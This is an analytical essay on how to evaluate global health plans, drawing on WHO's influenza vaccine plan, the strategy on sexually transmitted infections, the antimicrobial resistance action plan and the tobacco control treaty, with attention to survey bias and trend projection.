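Self-reports did better in *Individual and contextual factors of influence on adherence to antiretrovirals among people*, a study of HIV patients in Rio de Janeiro. Patients' reports of taking their medicine correlated with the amount of virus recorded in their medical files. The researchers asked only about the previous four days, and they first told patients that taking the medicine regularly is difficult, to make it easier to admit missed doses.

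*Quality of care of Egyptian asthmatic children*, a survey of how closely clinicians follow asthma guidelines, cites earlier studies suggesting that doctors sometimes overstate and sometimes understate what they do, compared with patients' charts or surveys of patients. An evaluator therefore can't correct ratings by subtracting a fixed amount from each one.

None of these studies is about a global plan, so the 43 points should not be applied to one. But the studies suggest that the plan ratings are no more accurate than the patients' reports. The patients were describing their own behaviour, while the influenza respondents were judging ten years of progress across the world, most of which they had only heard about.

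### Why ratings go wrong

The results of the influenza survey depended on who was asked. Respondents from middle-income countries thought cheaper vaccines were particularly important for increasing seasonal vaccination, but those from high-income countries did not. Respondents from lower-middle-income countries ranked purchasing policies that favour local vaccines first among the ways to keep new factories going, while those from high-income countries ranked them second from last.

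In an invented example, people from high-income countries give cheaper vaccines an average importance of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1, and everyone else gives 0.8. With 55% of replies from high-income countries, as in WHO's survey, the overall average is 0.47. Weighting the replies by population, with 16% of the weight on high-income countries, would raise it to 0.70 without anyone changing their mind. Nannei and colleagues acknowledge that they heard from few people in poorer countries and from many on the supply side.

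People who choose not to reply can distort the results in the same way. WHO advertised its survey openly, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. Among the 14 funded manufacturers, however, we know that three did not take part. Taaffe and colleagues report that nine of the 14 eventually got a vaccine approved, or 64%. If the three that did not take part were all among the five that never got a vaccine approved, the success rate among the 11 that replied would be 82%. This is only a possibility, because Nannei and colleagues do not identify the three. Response rates can also be much lower. *Sustaining Local Production of Influenza Vaccines*, a survey about what keeps local producers in business, received replies from only 11 of 34 manufacturers.

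The available answers also affect the ratings. WHO's scale for progress had no middle option, so someone who thought progress had been fair had to choose between "good" and "poor". Many people would choose "good" out of politeness. The vaccine plan's scale had a middle option but started at "no contribution", so respondents could not say that the plan had done harm.

WHO's question was also very broad, covering everything that had happened worldwide in ten years. The survey of Indonesian doctors in *Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines* tried to limit answers distorted by poor memory or a wish to look good. It named a time period, asked about particular actions, avoided judgemental wording and promised confidentiality. A similar survey about the influenza plan might ask a health official whether her ministry bought seasonal vaccine in 2015, and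 whether it had done so in 2005.

Loyalty to the plan is harder to detect. WHO was surveying people about its own plan, and four of the eight people who wrote up the survey had also worked on the 2015 capacity estimates. They still reported that the goal had not been met, so there is little sign that they were protecting the plan. Respondents had loyalties too. About 20 of the 77 worked in manufacturing, and if each funded company sent one reply, about half of those 20 worked for companies that the plan had paid. Manufacturers were nevertheless harsher than other respondents about production capacity, although one would expect gratitude from companies that had received money.

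They may have been candid, or they may have had a reason to be pessimistic. WHO was about to discuss what would happen to funding after the plan closed, and a company that hopes for more support has little to gain by reporting that the job is done. Loyalty to a project can therefore lower a rating as well as raise it, and an evaluator who assumes that ratings are always inflated will adjust a lowered one in the wrong direction.

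One way to test raters' honesty is to ask about something that does not exist. The study in Egypt mixed made-up recommendations with real ones from the asthma guidelines, and few clinicians claimed to know the made-up ones. An evaluator could do the same by listing a fictitious progress report among a plan's real activities. If many people rate the report's contribution as "moderate", their other ratings deserve little trust.

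Even with better samples and wording, it would still be unclear what would have happened without the plan. For example, seasonal capacity grew from 500 million doses in 2006 to 1,467 million in 2015, an increase of 967 million. High-income countries had 1,017 million of the 2015 total. Even if they had also had all 500 million doses of capacity in 2006, they would have added 517 million, more than half of the increase. The plan's grants can't directly explain that part of the increase, because they went to manufacturers in poorer countries.

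Some of the other half would have come without the plan. According to *Seasonal influenza vaccine policy, use and effectiveness in the tropics and subtropics*, a review of the literature, supply in China had been growing by 18% a year since 2005, before the plan began. The 2009 influenza pandemic also gave governments and companies a reason to invest. Sparrow and colleagues plausibly credit the grants with part of the growth in poorer countries, but they do not estimate how much.

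Even candid respondents could not tell how much growth would have happened without the plan. Collecting more replies would not help, because averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everyone shares. If all 77 respondents credit the plan with growth that would have happened anyway, their average rating will overstate its effect. Employees of an AI company would have the same difficulty judging what a safety pledge had changed.

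### What surveys are good for

A count of doses can show that a country vaccinates few people, but people involved in the plan can explain why. Patients' reports about their medicines have the same advantage over a pill count. Garfield, Clifford and colleagues (2011), in *Suitability of measures of self-reported medication adherence for routine clinical use*, note that self-reports are cheap and can separate patients who decide not to take a medicine from those who forget. The two groups need different help. Similarly, one health ministry may want influenza vaccine but be unable to afford it, while another has decided that malaria matters more. Both would report zero doses, but a lower price would probably help only the first.

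Respondents to the influenza survey named specific obstacles, including high costs and competing health priorities in developing countries, and later evidence supports some of them. Meslé and colleagues tested a range of possible predictors of high coverage among older adults, including national vaccination policies, and found that only a country's economic output was statistically significant. Taaffe and colleagues report that high-income and upper-middle-income countries used 97% of the doses that governments and other buyers bought in 2022, and that buying in larger volumes does not lower the price.

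Researchers and manufacturers also described obstacles that outsiders would be unlikely to think of. Regulators judge new vaccines largely by a laboratory test of one kind of immune response, which may not suit vaccines that work in another way. Intellectual property rights restrict the use of a technique for engineering influenza viruses. People trying to speed up vaccine development need to know about these obstacles, and would not learn about them from production statistics.

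Surveys are also good at finding people who have never heard of a plan or its reports, as Hwang and colleagues did with the vaccine plan's progress reports. These answers deserve more trust than praise does, because they are slightly embarrassing to give and an immunisation manager gains nothing by pretending not to know about a report she was supposed to read.

The same applies to unintended effects, if the questionnaire lets respondents raise them. A plan that helps companies build factories may leave them without customers, and in their comments on production capacity, some respondents to the influenza survey doubted that the new capacity would last. In the 2015 figures, manufacturers had already cut or suspended 96 million doses of annual capacity, partly because demand had fallen, while new producers had added only 59 million. Companies that cut production also ordered fewer eggs, and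 could not be sure of restoring that supply in a pandemic. By 2019, six small factories had stopped making influenza vaccine, though seven new producers had started. Sparrow and colleagues do not say whether the plan had funded any of the six, but they concluded in 2021 that small producers struggle to survive, which matches the doubts respondents had expressed five years earlier.

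## Do global plans lead countries to write and fund plans of their own?

Most global plans work through national ones. After the World Health Assembly adopts a strategy, WHO expects each health ministry to write its own version, cost it, fund it and carry it out. Evaluators can count the countries that have a national plan without asking for anyone's opinion, and the number is often high. It is harder to find out whether governments would have written the plans anyway and whether they funded them.

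### Forty-two updated strategies

In 2016, WHO launched a global strategy on sexually transmitted infections. It set seven milestones for 2020, mostly about services, such as monitoring drug-resistant gonorrhoea in 70% of countries, and four targets for 2030 on disease and vaccination. *Assessment of country implementation of the WHO global health sector strategy* (Taylor, Wi and colleagues, 2022) reports on a questionnaire sent to all 194 member states, which 112 completed between October 2019 and March 2020. Of the 112, 103 (92%) knew of the global strategy and 72 had a national strategy. Forty-two had updated theirs since the launch, all using the global strategy as a reference.

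The global strategy reached the people who write national ones, and they made some use of it. But these figures can't show that any national strategy is different as a result, because ministries renew their strategies from time to time whether or not WHO has published a new one. If they did so every six years, about 58% of strategies would have come up for renewal in the three and a half years between the launch and the survey (3.5 ÷ 6), the same share that had updated theirs (42 of 72). Taylor and colleagues do not report how often countries normally renew, so we can't tell whether the launch prompted any updates.

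Countries could also very easily say they had used the plan "as a reference". A ministry that copied WHO's milestones into its own plan and budgeted for them could truthfully answer yes, and so could one that mentioned the document in a footnote. Respondents also had some reason to say yes, since they included staff of WHO's country offices and other United Nations agencies. Eighty-two states did not reply, and if none of them had a national strategy, the share with one would fall from 64% to 37%.

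Having a strategy was also a poor guide to what a country did. The table compares the richest and poorest respondents. HPV (human papillomavirus) is a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer.

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Has a national strategy | 12 of 30 | 16 of 19 |
| Includes HPV vaccine in its national schedule | 28 of 30 | 6 of 19 |
| Monitors drug-resistant gonorrhoea | 24 of 27 | 8 of 14 |

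Low-income countries were twice as likely to have a strategy but a third as likely to offer the vaccine. The difference is probably due to money. A rich country can vaccinate girls without a strategy document, while a written strategy may help a poorer country's ministry apply for international funding. Respondents named the Global Fund, an international fund for programmes against HIV and other diseases, as one of their two main sources of money besides their own governments, and 62 of the 72 national strategies were part of an HIV strategy.

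Countries can have a policy without reliably providing the service, as with testing for syphilis in pregnancy, which can cause stillbirth. Of 111 countries, 103 had a policy of testing every pregnant woman. The milestone was for 70% of countries to test at least 95% of pregnant women and give benzathine penicillin to 95% of those infected. Taylor and colleagues did not measure how many women clinics tested, but they found that 37 of 110 countries had run out of benzathine penicillin at some point in the previous four years, and that 30 of the 53 countries that answered a question about syphilis test kits had run out of those. They accept that having a policy is unlikely to reflect the level or quality of care.

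Respondents as a group met the milestones for monitoring infections and for offering services in ordinary clinics, but missed the 70% milestones for resistant gonorrhoea (64%) and HPV vaccine (59%).

The main aim was to reduce infections, with new cases of syphilis and of gonorrhoea each falling by 90% between 2018 and 2030. That requires a drop of more than 17% every year for twelve years (0.1^(1/12) ≈ 0.825). WHO's estimate of 376 million new cases a year of the four main curable infections is for 2016, so it describes only the starting point. Many governments could not tell whether they were on course. They mostly count the cases that clinics report, although many infections cause no symptoms, and few governments test samples of the population. Taylor and colleagues therefore could not compare the 42 updated strategies with a measured change in infections. They cite an interim WHO assessment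 from 2019, which found limited progress compared with HIV and hepatitis.

### Following a document into ministries

An evaluator could find out what "used as a reference" meant by reading the national strategies and interviewing the people who wrote them. Oliver and Parolin (2018), in *Assessing the policy and practice impact of an international policy initiative*, tried to trace the effects of the *State of the World's Midwifery 2014* in a similar way. That United Nations report has separate pages of figures for each country. They gathered news stories, social media posts, academic citations and interviews covering the 18 months after its launch, and sorted the changes they found into categories such as opinions, skills, government policy and behaviour.

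Oliver and Parolin found many changes at the national level. Mexico set up a national group to increase the number of midwifery schools, Laos approved the constitution of a midwifery society, and Morocco approved a basic education curriculum. Several countries wrote their own versions of the report. According to interviewees, midwives' associations and their allies took their country's figures to officials, often at a national workshop, and used them to argue for changes, some of which others had already recommended. Oliver and Parolin found no changes in the category of everyday behaviour.

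Unlike a time series of midwife numbers, tracing of this kind can show that a document reached a ministry, who brought it and what they did with it. It can also rule out some effects, since a committee that began work before the launch can't be a result of it. And it can show which channels mattered. Media mentions of the report fell to fewer than five a month by January 2015, but Laos approved its midwifery society late that year, so publicity probably didn't keep the work going.

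But tracing can't show how much would have happened anyway. Moroccan officials might have cited the report to justify a curriculum they were already preparing. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a series on midwifery around the same time, and one interviewee could hardly separate their effects. Oliver and Parolin say they cannot directly attribute the changes to the report, but elsewhere they write that it "led to positive, significant change in many participating countries", which is more than their evidence supports.

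Oliver and Parolin's sample was also narrow. They approached 72 of the roughly 900 people who had contributed to the report, and 19 took part. Ten of the 19 worked for United Nations agencies and two for governments. They recorded what these people believed had changed and did not examine policy documents or statistics on maternal deaths, though they reasonably doubt that deaths would have changed so soon.

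An evaluator could trace a global plan's influence more convincingly by comparing a ministry's draft from before the launch with its final text, looking for targets that could only have come from the global plan, and including countries where nothing seemed to happen. For the 42 strategies on sexually transmitted infections, she could count how many ministries had adopted the 95% testing milestone and how many had only cited WHO. She would still not know whether clinics tested more women, just as a reader can't tell what an AI company's engineers do from a reference to a summit in its published policy.

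### From 170 plans to 18 budgets

The best evidence on funding comes from the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2015. Bacteria and other microbes become resistant when they evolve so that medicines no longer kill them, and unnecessary use of antibiotics speeds this up. Researchers estimate that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and played a part in 4.71 million.

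The global action plan on antimicrobial resistance depends on national action plans. Every year, WHO and its counterparts for food and agriculture (FAO), the environment (UNEP) and animal health (WOAH) ask each government how far its plan has progressed. The table shows the 2024 answers from 186 of 194 countries, as reported in *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH, 2025).

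| What the government reported | Countries | Share of those with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| It has a national plan | 170 | 100% |
| It is carrying out the plan | 124 | 73% |
| It has costed and budgeted the plan and monitors it | 54 | 32% |
| Its national budget includes money for the plan | 18 | 11% |

In 2017, only 79 countries had reported a plan. Part of the rise comes from more governments answering the survey, but the global plan very probably caused most of it. This claim is easier to accept than most claims about the effects of global plans. Governments had promised at a United Nations meeting in 2016 to write these plans, and it is hard to think of another reason for so many countries to write the same kind of plan on the same subject within a few years.

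Governments were much slower to pay. Sixteen of the 18 countries with money in the national budget were high-income and two were upper-middle-income. None of the 73 lower-middle-income and low-income countries that replied had set any money aside. Yet low-income countries were the income group most likely to have costed and budgeted their plans (42%, against 34% of high-income countries). The strategies on sexually transmitted infections showed a similar pattern. Low-income countries may have costed their plans to attract donors, since WHO and its partners recommend costed plans as a basis for raising outside funds.

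The figure of 18 understates what governments spend. When a hospital hires a nurse to prevent infections, for example, it contributes to the plan from its own budget. More than 100 countries said they were carrying out a plan without a specific provision for it, and they must be paying for at least some of the work from ordinary budgets or with outside money. The four organisations recommend putting the main activities into each ministry's ordinary budget, but an outsider then can't tell extra spending from spending that would have happened without the plan.

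Progress stalled in 2024, which is discouraging. The share of countries with a costed, budgeted and monitored plan rose from 19% in 2021 to 29% in 2024, but all of that rise came before 2024. *Unlocking AMR Financing* (2025), a briefing from ReAct, a network that works on antibiotic resistance, reports that 29% of countries had costed plans in 2023 and 11% had money for them in the national budget. In 2024, the figures were 29% and 10%. That year, governments agreed at the United Nations that at least 60% of countries, or 117, should have funded plans by 2030. If "funded" means money in the national budget, about 16 more countries would have to start providing it each year from 2024.

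### Did antibiotic use fall?

Antibiotic use was rising before the plan. Jørgensen, Nguyen Thanh and colleagues (2025), in *Association between national action and trends in antibiotic resistance*, found that use per person increased in 50 of 65 countries between the first and second halves of 2000–2016. Resistance to carbapenems, which doctors keep as a last resort, rose in 20 of 28 countries.

Miner, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of implementation of World Health Organization National Action Plans*, tested whether national plans changed antibiotic sales in 37 countries whose plans began between January 2013 and January 2018. They used an interrupted time series, which compared sales in the two years after each plan began with a projection from the previous two years. On average, sales dropped by about 1% when a plan began and then by a further 0.14% a quarter relative to the earlier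 trend. After eight quarters, sales were 1.8% below the projection (calculated from unrounded figures). The margin of error ran from 8.7% below the projection to 5.6% above it, so the plans may have had no effect.

Results varied widely between countries around this average. Sales were significantly below the projection in Jordan (20%), South Africa (33%) and Indonesia (38%), and significantly above it in Peru (13%), Vietnam (53%) and Thailand (65%). A planning document is unlikely to raise or cut sales by half in two years. Miner and colleagues suggest that economic, political or epidemic conditions may have influenced these results. If so, events unrelated to the plans caused much larger changes than any plan could have, and a method that relies on two years of earlier data can't separate the effects of the plans from those of other events.

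All the plans in the study included better use of antimicrobials among their objectives, but of the 26 available in English, only seven had reducing use as an explicit goal, and three set a measurable target. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone drafting a global plan, because it shows that countries kept the global objective but most left out a commitment that someone could later check.

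The null result has limits. Two years is a short time for a plan to work, particularly one with little money, and the study tested each plan's start date, whether or not the government had funded it. Lower sales are also the wrong goal in countries where people die because they can't get antibiotics. On the other hand, the sample contained too many rich countries, which Miner and colleagues think would make plans look more effective than they are.

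Improvements might take longer to appear. AMR Insights' *Evaluation of antimicrobial resistance governance across 193 countries* (2026), a summary of a study covering 2017–2022, reports measurable improvements after about five years. The average score for how well countries govern the problem rose from 30.7 to 44.5 out of 100 over the study period. A five-year delay would be compatible with finding nothing after two years. But if the outcomes cover the same six years, only countries that had plans at the start could show a five-year effect, and those probably had the keenest governments. The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted antibiotic sales in the middle of the period.

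Other studies compare countries, which overstates the benefits of national plans. AMR Insights' *Global policy responses to antimicrobial resistance, 2021–22* (2025) summarises an analysis of 161 national plans in which countries with higher governance scores had fewer deaths and less illness from resistant infections. Rich countries had the highest scores, and they also have better hospitals and cleaner water, which reduce infections with or without a plan.

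Jørgensen and colleagues allowed for such differences. They scored 73 countries from 0 to 4 on the action governments reported in 2016–17, and found that higher scores went with slower growth in antibiotic use, even after adjusting for income, health workers, climate and livestock. But they examined trends from 2000 to 2016, because countries had had little time to act on the 2015 plan. If the link is causal, it is evidence that national action works and that some governments were taking it before the Assembly asked them to. The link was also almost absent among low- and middle-income countries alone. They call for a study of the years since 2015.

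Recent estimates of resistance itself are available, but there is no clear trend since the plan. WHO estimates that in 2023, 45% of *E. coli* bloodstream infections worldwide were resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, a major group of antibiotics, ranging from 20% in its European region to 71% in its African region. Comparing such figures over time is risky because reporting of bloodstream infections has grown by about 23% a year since 2016, and a change in the average may only reflect which countries report. In farm and other animals, antimicrobial use per kilogram fell by 5% worldwide from 2020 to 2022. It fell by 23% in Europe and 20% in Africa but rose by 43% in the Middle East. Without an earlier trend for comparison, two years of data can't show whether the plan contributed.

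### The 2026 revision

In May 2026, the World Health Assembly adopted an updated plan for 2026–2036, according to WHO's *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate* describes a months-long dispute before the adoption over how countries should share medical technologies. Governments seldom argue for months over a text they expect to ignore, so the dispute is a small sign that they think the plan has some force.

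The World Health Assembly's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026), the version sent to delegates, attributes slow progress to inadequate financing and weak accountability. It sensibly proposes that governments build the work into their ordinary health, farming and environmental programmes, and that independent monitoring and external evaluation supplement the yearly self-assessment. Independent checks would improve on self-assessment alone. Jørgensen and colleagues found that about a quarter of countries reported less action in 2023 than in 2016–17, and suggest that some of them may have begun to answer more accurately.

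However, the draft is weak on funding. It contains the sentence "countries should increase domestic financing" but no amount or date, though the United Nations target for funded plans still applies.

The plan's main target is to cut deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10% by 2030. Researchers expect 169 million such deaths between 2025 and 2050, or about 6.5 million a year, compared with 4.7 million in 2021. If governments held the number at 4.7 million a year, they would miss the target but still save many lives compared with the forecast.

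### How often practice followed paper

For antimicrobial resistance, about one national plan in three had a costed budget and monitoring, and one in nine had money in the national budget. The strategy on sexually transmitted infections can't be judged in the same way, because Taylor and colleagues asked who paid for services but not whether governments had funded their strategies. The shortages of penicillin and test kits suggest that many governments had not fully funded their strategies. Oliver and Parolin's interviewees named lack of money as a key obstacle to acting on the midwifery report.

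Changes in practice are even rarer, or at least harder to find. Of the 26 low-income countries that answered the 2024 survey on antimicrobial resistance, 22 had a national programme or operational plan for preventing infections in health care but had not carried it out, or had done so in only some facilities. Three had carried theirs out nationwide, compared with 39 of 62 high-income countries.

The same gap exists between laws and their implementation. In 2024, 172 of 186 countries reported rules on prescribing and selling antimicrobials for human use, but *Antimicrobial resistance*, a commentary from WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office, describes such rules as poorly implemented in all but a few countries.

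Governments probably write more plans than they fund because writing a plan is easier. A few officials can draft one in some months, but a health minister who wants to fund it has to take money from another programme or persuade the finance ministry to provide more. The global bodies also made it easy for governments to stop after writing a plan, since those with unfunded plans still counted towards the 170.

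Some of these governments may have changed more than the figures show. But only 92 of the 186 countries had a system for monitoring antimicrobial sales, so about half could not tell whether their own plan had reduced use.

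## Did the global tobacco treaty reduce smoking?

Governments that write plans without funding them might act differently if the law required it. WHO's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control allows a partial test, because it places legal duties on governments that ratify it. But the treaty is as hard to evaluate as the vaccine plan, because nearly every country has joined. It had 183 parties in March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*.

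In February 2025, on the treaty's twentieth anniversary, WHO's director-general said that the share of people who use tobacco had fallen by a third since it took effect (UN News, *WHO marks 20 years of its lifesaving tobacco control treaty*, 2025). But cigarette consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so some of that fall would have happened anyway. Two teams have estimated how much, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether the treaty helped.

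### Legal duties without an enforcer

The World Health Assembly adopted the treaty in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. Its measures include tobacco taxes, smoke-free public places, health warnings on packets, advertising bans and help for people who want to quit.

According to Cancer Council Victoria's *Implementation, compliance and enforcement of the WHO FCTC* (2019), no central body can enforce these duties or apply sanctions, but most countries take seriously the obligations they have chosen to accept. Parties report on their own progress through a questionnaire. The WHO FCTC Secretariat, which runs the treaty, has revised it, so most indicators in the Secretariat's 2025 progress report differ from those in earlier rounds.

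The parties also created a voluntary review, in which governments would examine each other's progress remotely and offer support. It never began because too few governments were interested. According to the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control (2025), a campaign group, a report to the parties then proposed either reconsidering a compulsory review or suspending the voluntary one. The lack of interest suggests that many governments, despite accepting a binding treaty, do not want outsiders to look closely at what they have done.

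The treaty has helped governments defend tobacco laws in court. *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* (Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues, 2018) reports that courts and tribunals dismissed all the challenges tobacco companies and their allies brought against plain packaging in Australia and the United Kingdom and large warnings in Uruguay. Chung-Hall and colleagues expect the rulings to encourage similar laws elsewhere. A government can cite a treaty to defend a law it wants, even if nobody can use the treaty to force a reluctant government to pass one.

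### How to extend a trend

An interrupted time series analysis, the method used in the antibiotic sales study, fits one line to the years before an event and another to the years after it. The second line can start above or below the extension of the first (a level change) and can be steeper or flatter (a slope change).

Suppose adults in a country smoked 2,000 cigarettes each in the year their government ratified a treaty, and the number had been falling by 20 a year. Ratification brings an immediate drop of 30 cigarettes, which is the level change. Consumption then falls by 25 a year instead of 20, and the extra 5 a year is the slope change.

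| Years after ratification | Extended trend | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,980 | 1,945 | 35 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1,845 | 55 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 1,720 | 80 |

After ten years, the treaty has cut consumption by 80 cigarettes per adult, 30 from an immediate drop and 50 from a change in the trend afterward.

Real figures vary from year to year, so the evaluator also works out how large a difference could arise by chance. As with antibiotic sales, she still can't separate the treaty's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as rising incomes. Researchers studied salt in the English diet with the same method, which has the same weakness there.

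Another approach is to forecast smoking from the characteristics of each country. Suppose that before the treaty, each extra $1,000 of income per person went with 40 more cigarettes per adult a year. If incomes then rise by $3,000, the forecast rises by 120 cigarettes, from 2,000 to 2,120. If people actually smoke 2,050, consumption has risen but is still 70 below the forecast. Unlike a simple trend, this method can allow for rising incomes, but the forecast can be badly wrong if the link between income and smoking changes.

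### No change in cigarette sales

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to annual cigarettes per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which together account for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. Hoffman, Mammone and colleagues spent two years collecting these figures from statistical agencies, ministries and other sources for *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015* (2019). Where they could, they checked sales against production plus imports minus exports.

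Neither method showed a significant worldwide change after 2003. The result was the same when the researchers moved the starting point to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the treaty became binding on each country. It was also the same when they left out China.

The trend method sets a higher bar than it seems to because Hoffman and colleagues analysed the yearly change in consumption, and the yearly fall was already growing by about 1.7 cigarettes a year before 2003. If that trend had continued, consumption would have been falling about 17 cigarettes a year faster in 2013 than in 2003. A country where smoking kept falling at its 2003 pace would therefore appear to have slowed down. Hoffman and colleagues' best estimate was that the yearly fall became 24 cigarettes smaller after 2003, with an uncertainty range from 1 larger to 49 smaller. This is closer to a slowdown than to the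 hoped-for acceleration, but part of the slowdown could have happened because no decline can speed up forever.

The world average looks flat with the forecasting method because richer and poorer countries moved in opposite directions. The forecasts used data on each country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and human development. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more.

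The first of these figures is hard to believe as an effect of the treaty. In the team's own data, the average British adult smoked 876 cigarettes in 2010 and the average American 1,235. A gap of over 1,000 probably means the forecast for rich countries was much too high. The trend method found no significant change in high-income countries. Its best estimate was that smoking fell by about 20 more cigarettes a year than before, or roughly 200 over a decade. The two methods agree better on low- and middle-income countries, where the decline slowed.

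Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the European Union's entry rules, which required new members to control tobacco, explain part of the fall in smoking in rich countries, and that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer ones. They also raise the possibility that stricter laws in rich countries pushed tobacco companies to concentrate their marketing and lobbying on poorer ones, in which case the treaty may have done some harm.

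Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, said the study "sets a new gold standard for how to evaluate international laws" in York University's *Global tobacco control treaty is leaving some countries vulnerable* (2019). He and his colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they write that their methods cannot establish cause with certainty, that ten years may be too short to see an effect, and that cigarette sales do not cover water pipes, chewing tobacco or loose tobacco.

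### Fewer young smokers

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, studied smokers rather than cigarette consumption. They compared the ten years before each country ratified the treaty with the ten years after, in 170 countries, and analysed China separately. They counted smokers aged 10 to 24, because most lifelong smokers start by 25 and young people respond most to prices. For people aged 45 to 59, they used the quit ratio, the share of past and present smokers who had quit.

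Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million (15.5%) fewer smokers under 25 than earlier trends projected. The uncertainty range is 0.7% to 33.2%, so the effect could be tiny or about twice the estimate. The share of young people who smoked was 7.5% lower than projected, with a narrower range of 4.5% to 10.6%. The quit ratio was 1.8% higher than projected, meaning about 2 million more people had quit.

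The number of young smokers fell 28% below the projection in 23 countries where tobacco tax rose by at least ten percentage points of the price of the best-selling brand between 2008 and 2012. In the 137 countries with smaller tax changes, it fell 11.5% below. Paraje and colleagues estimate that there would have been 44 million fewer young smokers if every country had matched the 23. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove taxes were responsible, and governments that raise tobacco tax sharply are probably taking other measures against smoking too.

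### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every choice their authors made.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, with China separate |
| Outcome | Cigarettes per adult | Smokers under 25; quitting at ages 45–59 |
| Starting point | 2003, with other dates as checks | Year each country ratified |
| Years before it | From 1970 | Ten |
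| Data | Sales and similar records | Surveys, with a model filling the gaps |
| World result | No significant change | 15.5% fewer young smokers |
| High-income countries | Over 1,000 cigarettes below forecast | Youth smoking rate 11.5% above projection |
| Poorer countries | Over 500 cigarettes above forecast | Low-income: 55% fewer young smokers |

The choice of start date explains little of the disagreement. Paraje and colleagues object that only five countries ratified the treaty in 2003, but the earlier team also tested each country's own ratification date and found no effect.

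The choice of outcome matters more. A treaty can stop teenagers from starting without much effect on total sales, because most smokers are older. The 24 million young people and 2 million quitters together equal about 2.4% of the world's 1.1 billion smokers. Even in China, where the average adult smoked 2,145 cigarettes in 2010, a 2.4% cut would be about 50 cigarettes a year. Hoffman and colleagues' forecasting method could not have detected a cut that small, because a worldwide change was significant only if it reached 364 cigarettes. Both teams could therefore be right about the world as a whole.

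The treaty's stated aim doesn't settle which outcome is the better measure. Article 3, in the text published by Global Health Rights, commits parties to reducing the prevalence of tobacco use, meaning the share of people who use it. *A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in daily smoking across 22 countries* reports that the share of people aged 15 or over who smoked fell from 27.8% to 19.6% between 1990 and 2019, but the number of smokers rose from 0.99 to 1.14 billion because the population grew. The 7.5% fall in prevalence is the measure closest to the treaty's aim, but it covers only young people.

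Studies disagree about poorer countries partly because they cover different ones. Hoffman and colleagues had data for 41 low- and middle-income countries, only five of them low-income, and weighted the average by population. China has a large weight in such an average, and its annual consumption rose by 0.75 million tonnes of cigarettes in the decade to 2013. Paraje and colleagues had 21 low-income countries, which gained most in their projections. In China, the share of under-25s who smoke rose from 10.7% at ratification to 13.1% afterwards. Paraje and colleagues left China out of the world total because state-owned companies supply most of its tobacco and have an interest in keeping sales up. This is a fair reason to analyse China separately, but leaving out about a third of the world's smokers probably makes the treaty look more effective than it was.

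The largest problem is projecting the trend from before ratification. Paraje and colleagues tried five models for each group, some straight lines and some curves, and kept the one that best fitted the data. But curves that fit ten past years well can give very different projections for the next ten. In an invented country, 10.0% of young people smoke ten years before ratification, 9.5% five years before and 9.2% at ratification. A straight line through these figures projects about 8.4% ten years later. A curve through the same points, which assumes the decline is coming to an end, projects 9.2%. If the actual figure is 8.6%, the treaty looks slightly harmful compared with the line's projection and clearly helpful compared with the curve's.

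The low-income result probably has this problem. Youth smoking in those countries barely changed, from 8.7% before ratification to 8.6% at ratification and 8.2% afterwards, but Paraje and colleagues report that prevalence ended up 36.8% below the projection. The projection must therefore have been about 13% (8.2 ÷ 0.632), which implies that youth smoking would have risen by half after a decade in which it had barely moved. They fitted the trend before ratification with a cubic curve, the most flexible of their options. Rising incomes and tobacco marketing might have increased smoking in poor countries, but ten flat years give little reason to expect such a large increase.

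Hoffman's team had also argued that some data can't be used to tell whether the treaty reduced smoking. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, publishes smoking figures for every country and year, and fills the gaps with a statistical model. Hoffman and colleagues object that the model smooths out sudden changes, which an interrupted time series is designed to detect.

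Paraje and colleagues used figures from the same institute, which draw on 3,625 surveys to cover 204 countries and territories over 31 years. Even if no two surveys covered the same place and year, the model must have supplied over 40% of the figures (2,699 of 6,324). They acknowledge that smoothing could affect their estimates. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with the 65 countries that had the most surveys, which is reassuring, although the figures for those countries went through the same model.

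Smoothing would tend to blur a sudden drop, so it is more likely to hide such an effect than to create a false one. A gradual change in the trend could still be visible. Smoothing also removes the year-to-year scatter that evaluators use to judge whether a change is due to chance, so the later study's margins of error are probably too narrow. Sales records miss smuggled cigarettes and don't show who smokes.

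The treaty may have modestly reduced smoking among young people, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which curve is used. Neither study supports the claim that the treaty changed the global trend in smoking.

### The treaty and the policies it recommends

Tobacco control policies themselves work. Chung-Hall and colleagues reviewed 128 studies for the treaty's official impact assessment and found consistent evidence that higher taxes, comprehensive smoking and advertising bans, health warnings and help with quitting reduce smoking or its risks. *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* (Flor, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the world would have had about 100 million fewer smokers if 155 countries had adopted the strictest bans and warnings and high cigarette prices in 2009.

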